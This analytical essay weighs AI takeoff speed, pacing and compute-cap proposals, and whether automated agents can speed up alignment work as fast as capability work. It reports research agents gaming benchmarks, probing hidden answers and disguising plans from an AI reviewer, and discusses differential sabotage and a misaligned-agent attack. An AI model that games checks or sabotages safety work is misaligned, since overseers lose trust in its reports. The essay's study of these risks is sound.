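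Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offered two thought experiments in the discussion of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024). If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then carried on where they had left off, the takeoff would be no faster than it would have been without the pause. A delay creates an overhang only if something useful to AI keeps growing in the meantime. But if a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, people might wake up to extremely powerful AGI. Faster progress can therefore also cause a sudden takeoff, depending on what people speed up.

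### Altman's plans for more chips

The discussion was about Altman's plans to raise money for chip production, reportedly as much as $7 trillion. A low overhang was one of his reasons for wanting AGI soon, and the critics thought making far more chips would undermine that reason. Byrnes noted that most people who expect AGI to come from current methods think limited chip supply is a large part of what prevents dangerous AI from being built now. If they are right, anyone who wants the slowest possible takeoff should leave that bottleneck in place for as long as possible.

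Altman's defenders replied that chips don't add to an overhang if they are used immediately. Developers would see the results as each new cluster came online, so progress would be fast but continuous. One reader, who worked on AI chips, added that specialised chips run only certain kinds of network well and might be of little use for a dangerous new design.

This is a fair answer to the worry about sudden jumps, but it doesn't make the takeoff slow. Once AI systems do much of the research, a company with more chips can run more of these systems at once, which shortens the takeoff. A later addition to the original critique notes that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Spending on this scale probably brings AGI closer, but it is hard to see how it would give people more time once the takeoff has begun.

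### What is a late month worth?

Hadshar and Lintz give three reasons why time during takeoff is more valuable. Safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Governments, which often regulate in response to events, can see what they are regulating. The public can get used to AI, and learn to resist its harmful uses, by living with it.

Suppose that each month before takeoff lowers the risk of catastrophe by u, and each month during takeoff lowers it by v. If hurrying gives up b early months and gains d late ones, it lowers the risk only if

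dv > bu, or equivalently v/u > b/d.

One reader estimated b and d by considering a pause. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, so developers would make up some of the lost ground afterwards. The reader guessed that hardware and algorithms matter about equally, so a six-month pause now would leave three fewer months later. On that estimate, refusing to pause gives up six months now to keep three later, which makes sense only if a late month is worth more than two early ones.

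Another reader thought late months were ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make this an excellent trade. Christiano's guesses about speeding up language model agents implied only breaking even. Nobody has measured these quantities, and reasonable guesses fall both above and below the break-even point.

The ratio also varies with the kind of work. Researchers who need a powerful model to experiment on can do little before it exists. But suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and set up a regulator, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. The government then has to start at least six months before the takeoff to finish by the end of it, even if the danger is still hard to see.

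### Work that takes years

Byrnes made the same point about research. He accepted that much of the essential safety work would happen at the last moment, when people had dangerous systems in front of them, and said he wouldn't be too surprised if this was 90% of the useful hours. But that rush will come whenever AGI does, whether in five years or fifty. A longer wait leaves more time for other work, such as clarifying basic concepts and teaching more researchers about the problem. Some of that work takes years, however many people join in.

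Byrnes's opponent in that exchange compared AI with aviation, arguing that the jet engine came only after many generations of aircraft and that engineers learn far more from building a machine than from thinking about it first. Byrnes replied that Enrico Fermi had thought of control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor, and that the rods worked as designed. The opponent said that turning the idea into working rods had probably taken more than 99% of the labour. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that Fermi could have waited until the reactor was running to think of them.

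Early work can also make late work more productive, which the simple test above doesn't account for. Suppose a method for inspecting neural networks takes five years to develop and doubles what researchers achieve in each month of takeoff. With five years of preparation and a 12-month takeoff, they achieve as much as they would in 24 months of takeoff without the method. With three years of preparation and an 18-month takeoff, they have more late time but achieve only 18 months' worth of work, because the method isn't ready.

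### Can anyone choose a slow takeoff?

The first person to reply to Hadshar and Lintz objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Hadshar and Lintz agreed that no one could choose it directly, but they thought companies might have more control over when AGI arrives.

Another reader defended acceleration as a bet between two possible worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

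On these figures, a company should accelerate unless it is about 98% sure that it is in the first world. But this result depends almost entirely on the increase from 5% to 50%, for which the reader gave no evidence. Suppose instead that acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 10% to 0% in the first world and raises it from 40% to 50% in the second. Accelerating would then be better only if the second world is more likely than the first. Averaging over possible worlds is a sensible way to deal with something nobody controls, but it can't show that accelerating is safer unless we already have good reason to think it helps a lot in at least one of them.

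### The slowdown inside the argument for speed

Even if this is the safest path, it could still be very dangerous. Hadshar and Lintz said the case for surviving it was the one they understood least, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is. They mentioned the encouraging results so far, the advantages of language models and the hope that AI would help with safety research. They also expected the leading companies to coordinate once a test revealed dangerous abilities, and to slow down before releasing anything truly dangerous.

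Before the takeoff, a company that hurries may be trading less valuable months for more valuable ones. Once the takeoff has begun, hurrying cuts into the more valuable months. So if late time is worth so much more than early time, the case for going fast early also implies that developers should slow down later and try to make the takeoff last.

A company could reply at every stage that the most valuable months are still to come and that it should hurry through the present ones too, until no months were left. To use the argument honestly, a developer would have to decide in advance what would show that the valuable period had begun.

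### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the period when extra time matters most has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he says, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

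Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind in 2026. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

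His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as the two sides can verify compliance.

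Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that progress will still seem fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier.

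His argument fits the premise that time is worth more later, but it is less convincing about 2023. He shows that researchers could have learned little about advanced AI from the models they had then, but governments could have used the time to write laws and test ways to verify an agreement, and companies could have let in the outside evaluators that Anthropic is only now admitting. These steps would have made it easier to slow down in 2026.

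In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may well gain from a rule that slows everyone equally. This is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, but it isn't evidence about whether the pace is too fast.

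### Has the valuable period begun?

METR's measurements support Amodei's claim that AI is advancing faster. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days, or about 6.5 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) put it at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons grow a little less than fourfold a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one.

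This makes a large difference to how long a takeoff lasts. Suppose safety work is most valuable while AI goes from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. That is just over six doublings, which would take 40 months at the older rate and 22 at the newer one. The faster pace would remove about 18 months of the time Altman's argument was supposed to protect.

The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large equals only about four months of progress.

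It is less clear how well these tasks represent real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. At METR's doubling rate, a 33-fold gap corresponds to about 18 months of progress. Naam also found that the task lengths OpenAI measured internally grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the internal figures are the better guide, people may have considerably more time than the benchmarks suggest.

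METR has also looked directly for the effect on research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop that contribution from growing. Outsiders can't easily check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

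Tom Davidson studies how AI might speed up its own development. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he now thinks it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold researchers back, although it hasn't prevented a doubling of speed so far.

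These findings also bear on the claim that an early AGI brings a slow takeoff. The industry took the early route, and progress sped up as AI began to do more of the research. We can't know whether a later start would have led to an even faster takeoff. But Hadshar and Lintz focused mainly on unused computing power and poor coordination as causes of a fast takeoff, and AI doing research can speed up progress without either.

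### OpenAI's chief scientist and its training pause

A week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist reached a similar conclusion. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce those standards.

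He expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress, because models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what they were doing. He also thinks developers have no satisfactory theory of how models will apply their training to new situations, and are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. This supports the premise that time matters most late in development, because some safety work may depend on systems that don't exist yet.

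OpenAI reported on 26 August that it had already paused reinforcement learning training and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, Mink writes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. About a week later, it launched GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The pause delayed some future training but didn't stop the company from releasing a finished model.

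Mink also points out that Pachocki's essay doesn't say what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who would enforce it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier, yet he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the research community. Without an agreement, he has good reasons to keep doing work that he would prefer everyone did more slowly.

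### What restraint can buy

Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the risk from AI came up earlier, now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to slow or stop capability development for safety's sake. His basic argument is that safety work takes time, and if people don't have enough time at one stage to make sure the next won't destroy humanity, they will fail. This holds even if AI does most of the safety research, he says, because AI would need time to do it too.

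Carlsmith argues most strongly for "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if they get better evidence that they need to. He doesn't conclude that developers must stop now. Building the brakes avoids some of the uncertainty about when extra time becomes most valuable, because people can prepare to verify and enforce a slowdown before they agree on whether to have one. That preparation takes time early on, which a race would use up.

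He thinks computing power gives governments leverage because frontier AI needs so much of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are much harder to control. If better algorithms tripled what a chip can do each year, and governments capped training runs but couldn't stop this research, a hidden cluster with 1% of the permitted computing power could match the capped run's original performance in a little over four years. Restricting chips alone would therefore work for only a limited time, and for less time if the hidden cluster were larger.

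An agreement to stop is also easier to design than one that lets safety research continue and allows further development when it is safe. Countries that jointly evaluated new systems might have to share algorithms they would rather keep secret. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Badly planned restraint could also provoke a backlash, or build up an overhang that hits society before people have had time to adapt. He still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible.

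Slowing down can create a smaller overhang than a complete halt would. At fourfold growth a year, a three-month pause allows a jump of about 40% on restart, compared with a sixteenfold jump after a two-year pause. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. The rest would go to serving customers and to safety research. Companies would disclose how they used their chips, and auditors would check the disclosures. In the paper's example, a company starts out using 64% of its computing power for capability research.

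If such a company moved to their suggested cap of 15%, lifting the cap would let it multiply its capability research by 64/15, or about 4.3. This jump wouldn't grow over time, because research under the cap would expand along with the company's total computing power. Under a complete halt, the possible jump would grow every month. The cap still leaves an overhang, since a company can switch chips from serving customers to research, but regulators could raise the cap in small steps.

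Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a takeoff driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They don't expect the delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. By the test above, the cap is a favourable trade if their estimate is right, because it would add a year of late time while giving up little early time.

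Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure, but warns that companies could get around them fairly easily. He would combine them in sequence with safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and with limits on how much progress they may make at a time. Unlike pacing, he considers a pause a blunder if developers only resume later from a worse position. Pacing lets a government adjust the speed of development as it learns, whereas a pause with a fixed end mostly delays the same problem.

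### Do defenders need smarter models?

Pachocki sees defence against other AI as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and someone could deliberately train an agent to do harm. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. On this view, a slowdown might add months for safety research but leave people less protected during that time.

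The argument is more persuasive for using good models widely than for training better ones as fast as possible. Pachocki says there is a narrow window to improve the security of critical systems with the best models already available. Slower frontier development could give defenders more time to do that. Leicht describes the difficulty defenders face when an openly available equivalent of a powerful model comes out while they are still dealing with the original. A better defensive model doesn't help a hospital that hasn't yet installed the fixes the previous one found.

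Whether defenders gain overall depends on who slows down. Suppose the best defensive models are six months ahead of those that attackers can get. If everyone works at half speed, attackers take twelve months to reach the defenders' present level, and defenders have twice as long to use their advantage. If only the leading companies slow to half speed, attackers catch up in a year. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. But an attacker might need only a copy of an existing model.

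Pachocki himself doesn't think defence justifies racing ahead whatever the consequences. A developer could train specialised defensive models, or give defenders early access to new models, without advancing general capability at full speed. The developer would also have to be confident that the defensive models were aligned, since they would need access to the systems they were protecting. If nobody can monitor them well enough, building them faster would increase the danger they were meant to reduce.

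## Can AI speed up safety research as much as capability research?

Like Pachocki, many alignment researchers hope that more powerful AI will help with their work. If each generation of AI can help align the next, faster capability progress also speeds up safety progress. OpenAI adopted this plan in 2023, when its superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (quoted in Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, 2025). The team planned to use many copies of this researcher to align superintelligence in steps.

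Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer, and still favours this approach. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that researchers don't have to align superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They could read and understand the model's work because alignment research is their own field.

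Even if AI can speed up safety research, hurrying may lower the risk only if capability research speeds up less. Suppose AI makes both ten times as fast. Developers will then reach any given level of capability sooner, but they will have done the same amount of safety work by that point. On this argument, the speedup makes AI neither safer nor more dangerous, but anything AI doesn't accelerate, such as passing laws, falls behind.

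### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the problem as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI does the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely does work that lets them use more capable AI safely. That work includes alignment research, fixing security holes, watching for rogue agents, forecasting risks and helping rivals negotiate and verify agreements. The safety loop needs to either outpace the capability loop or give people the means to restrain it. If capability research relies on AI labour while alignment research still depends on people, he expects developers to quickly end up with systems they can't control, unless they show great restraint.

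Some people think AI can't help much with alignment until humans have made radical progress on it. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought humanity should first enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter humans. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it.

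He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety work but couldn't disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. If developers can slow down only for a limited time, this may be the best time to do it. But he isn't sure it exists. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or pass through the safe range too quickly for anyone to benefit. He also worries that AI will be able to automate capability research well before it can do the equivalent safety work.

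### How much safety each level of capability needs

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also writes about AI strategy, has tried to work out when the gap would matter most. His safety tax function gives the investment in safety that people need at each level of a technology's power. Write it as T(c, p), where c is capability and p is how confident people want to be of staying safe. Investment S is sufficient as long as

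S ≥ T(c, p).

Wanting more confidence raises T. Whether more capability raises or lowers it depends on what researchers discover.

For most technologies, T has little to do with people's ability to meet it. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do research or sign treaties. AI could help with both, so the AI available at one stage could affect how hard the next stage is.

Cotton-Barratt tentatively guesses that the tax for avoiding an existential catastrophe is low for early AGI, peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then falls. He thinks an AI about as smart as a person would struggle to build its own power base. It would also struggle to run a leading AI lab in secret, because it couldn't easily hide so much computing power. It might try to steer its developer from within, but the developer would have the advantage and could look for signs of this. The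 attack on Hugging Face shows that such systems can still do serious damage, though not on the scale of an existential catastrophe.

He expects the tax to be lower again for strong superintelligence, even though a misaligned one would be far more dangerous. By then, he thinks, researchers and their AI systems will have worked out much of the general theory and learned to build minds that reason safely by design. People would also understand the dangers better, making it easier to agree on costly precautions. The worst period comes in between, when AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but the methods for controlling it are still immature.

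The tax declines because somebody has done the research, not because capability has grown. A developer who rushed through the middle period might therefore find the tax still high at the end.

The middle period is also when AI is most likely to automate one field far ahead of another. People still set the pace in every field before it, and AI should do any kind of research well after it. During it, AI might be superhuman at capability research and mediocre at safety research, or the reverse. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research will probably be automated first because it has clearer measures of success, such as a model's test scores. Good safety research may also require a more philosophical kind of judgement, about questions that nobody can settle by experiment in time.

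He suspects that an AI with a deep enough understanding of a field could use its own judgement instead of relying on clear measures. If so, capability research would eventually lose its advantage, but it might keep that advantage through the most dangerous stage.

### What an uneven speed-up costs

Suppose a field puts 20% of its effort into safety and 80% into capability, a ratio of 0.25. AI then multiplies the output of safety work by 5 and that of capability work by 10. The effective ratio becomes

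(20 × 5) / (80 × 10) = 0.125,

which is half what it was, even though the field is doing five times as much safety work as before.

The ratio matters because it determines how much safety work is finished when the field reaches the next level of capability. If reaching that level takes 800 units of capability work, the field will have done 200 units of safety work by then at the old ratio but only 100 at the new one.

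To restore the old ratio, the field has to give safety a share x of its effort such that 5x / 10(1 − x) = 0.25. The answer is a third. This takes away a sixth of the effort that was going into capability, but the field would still do more than eight times as much capability work as it did before AI. In general, if the required ratio is R and AI multiplies safety work by a and capability work by b, the share is

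x = Rb / (a + Rb).

| Safety work multiplied by | Capability work multiplied by | Effective ratio if safety's share stays at 20% | Share needed for a ratio of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.125 | 33% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.025 | 71% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 11% |

A small difference in the share of time spent on checking can produce a large gap in how much AI speeds up research. If AI did everything else instantly while people still checked the work at their usual speed, capability research that used to spend 10% of its time on checking would become 10 times faster, while safety research that used to spend 20% would become 5 times faster.

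The most doubtful assumption is that the required ratio stays constant. If Cotton-Barratt is right, the ratio rises as AI approaches the peak. If it doubles to 0.5 while the multipliers stay at 5 and 10, safety needs half of all effort. The example also assumes that people and computing power can move freely between the two kinds of work, and that doubling the effort doubles the progress. But a capability researcher may not be much use in safety research at first, and extra people wouldn't speed up the slow projects Byrnes had in mind.

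### Agents that do alignment research

The multipliers in the example are invented, but several groups have begun to measure what AI can do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of nine AI agents an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This stands in for people trying to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

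(accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 0.97 of it in five days for about $18,000.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. They could submit answers to the same test as often as they liked, and they found ways to exploit it. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers hadn't foreseen these tricks. The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on the mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's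 own training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that they hadn't adapted the idea well enough.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten familiar faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable. It combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

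The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on each of the ten faults, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers covered, taking 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents did no better when they started from a person's idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150.

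The experiment closest to Leike's plan had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little work. But the score covers only the faults Sonnet was trying to fix, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

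They also doubt that safety research will keep up automatically. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and had a benchmark to score it. But some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and a new or very rare fault may have no benchmark at all. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

### Agents that choose experiments

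In October 2025, OpenAI's Altman set public targets for automating research in general: an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that the company later took a more cautious line, expecting AI to do "a significant fraction" of its research by then, in tandem with people. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that on 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its intern target, with a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and was making strong progress towards the 2028 goal.

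OpenAI's agents do 3.1 days of work for every day its people work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people delegate, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, since people still have to choose the work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of that choice by giving AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

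The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster rate continued, a developer could get much more out of the same computing power within a year, at least on problems like these.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so models have recently improved mainly in how quickly they reach a good solution. An AI reviewer examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component wholly new to the research literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either.

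Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, because researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, these drops could be due to chance, but losing about half the benefit would be proportionally as large as the gap between 10 and 5 in the worked example.

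This suggests that the important division is between research with a clear score and research without one. One TasteVal subject, making models resistant to adversarial prompts, is safety work. A creator of another benchmark acknowledges in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* that capability research also involves judgements that are hard to check. Safety research is probably affected more because more of it has no clear score.

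*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge safety research proposals before anyone has done the research. Experienced researchers rated proposals, discussed their disagreements and then rated the proposals again. The benchmark uses 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance.

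The two benchmarks don't show that AI is superhuman at capability research and hopeless at safety, because Baig and colleagues measured agreement with people's opinions, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn measured how experiments turned out. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten points. A fairer test would have the same models judge capability proposals as well.

### Work that is hard to check

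*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automated safety research could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Nobody can safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. People often get such judgements wrong, and experts may not agree on the right answer.

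Training agents to please human reviewers could make this worse, because it would tend to remove the mistakes reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a secret test of a model's loyalty in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly working against them, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance of a hostile model falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But suppose the studies all rest on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the studies provide no evidence if it is, the chance of a hostile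 model is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. As in Kaplan's network, agents built on the same model are likely to share their mistakes.

Other sciences usually correct their mistakes by trying again. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and dropped the idea after experiments and a better theory showed it was unnecessary. A developer who wrongly concludes that a superhuman AI is safe may not get another try. Capability researchers can recover from more of their mistakes, because a failed training method usually just produces a bad model.

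The usual reply is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying their agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have. Leike's plan also depends on checking being easier.

This is a good reply when the question is whether a training method improves a score, because a reviewer can test the method on new data. It is less helpful when the question is whether the score measures what people care about. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that AI assistance would be enough to let ordinary online workers judge new research in string theory. Wen and colleagues also expect that if developers reward only results, agents will produce ideas that are hard to verify.

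Checking new methods can take too long even when it is easier than inventing them. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. One person spending an hour on each would need about 40 working weeks to review them all. The researchers made each agent write a short paper explaining its method before training, and used other AI systems to compare the papers with the code. These AI reviewers can keep up with the agents, but people then have to trust the reviewers too.

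### An assistant with its own aims

An AI that wanted power would have a reason to do good capability work and bad safety work, which Carlsmith calls differential sabotage. This would reduce safety progress relative to capability progress without anyone seeing it, because the agents would appear to be doing plenty of safety research. It also undermines the reply about checking, since a reviewer who catches 95% of honest mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate ones from an assistant that knows what the reviewer tends to miss.

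Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to fool the AI reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 methods came in the top three for its fault. These results are reassuring about current agents, which weren't trying very hard to avoid detection and often gave themselves away in their written reasoning. They would be less reassuring about a model that could plan the same cheating without writing it down.

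In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deciding whether to trust research. People can evaluate the work itself, with AI help if necessary, or the process that produced it, for instance by studying how the AI behaves and how developers trained it. Evaluating the process may give them good reason to trust an argument they can't fully evaluate. Carlsmith suggests using agents first for experiments that people can check, and using much of that work to improve both kinds of evaluation.

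Bowkis and colleagues propose a test of this sort. One team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with the help of its own agents. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can give the second a clear score. Agents could then improve at reviewing the way they improve at mathematics, which would raise the multiplier for some of the safety work that now lags. The score would still cover only the errors the first team had thought of. For everything else, a developer who wants safety research to keep pace has to give it a larger share of people and computing power, which delays the next model.

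## Does it help if a careful developer gets there first?

A developer that delays its next model to work on safety may lose its place to a less cautious rival, unless it is far enough ahead. With a year's lead, it could spend six months on safety and still finish first. The case for a careful leader rests on this, as does Anthropic's bet on being at the frontier. The argument is that if AGI is coming anyway, the developers who take its dangers most seriously should lead, set standards for the others and use their lead to work on safety.

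Amodei writes in his pacing essay that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and to make AI companies compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies can reduce the risk by monitoring training more closely and by delaying when a situation looks dangerous. Both are costly, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused now, he argues, their rivals would catch up and companies would take bigger risks.

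How useful a lead is depends on its length. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a LessWrong critique by the pseudonymous CA23, describes Anthropic's real plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment work. CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month. A month is enough time for a round of tests, but not for research that takes years.

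### A model of the race

Racing for a lead also affects how careful other developers can be without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

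A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

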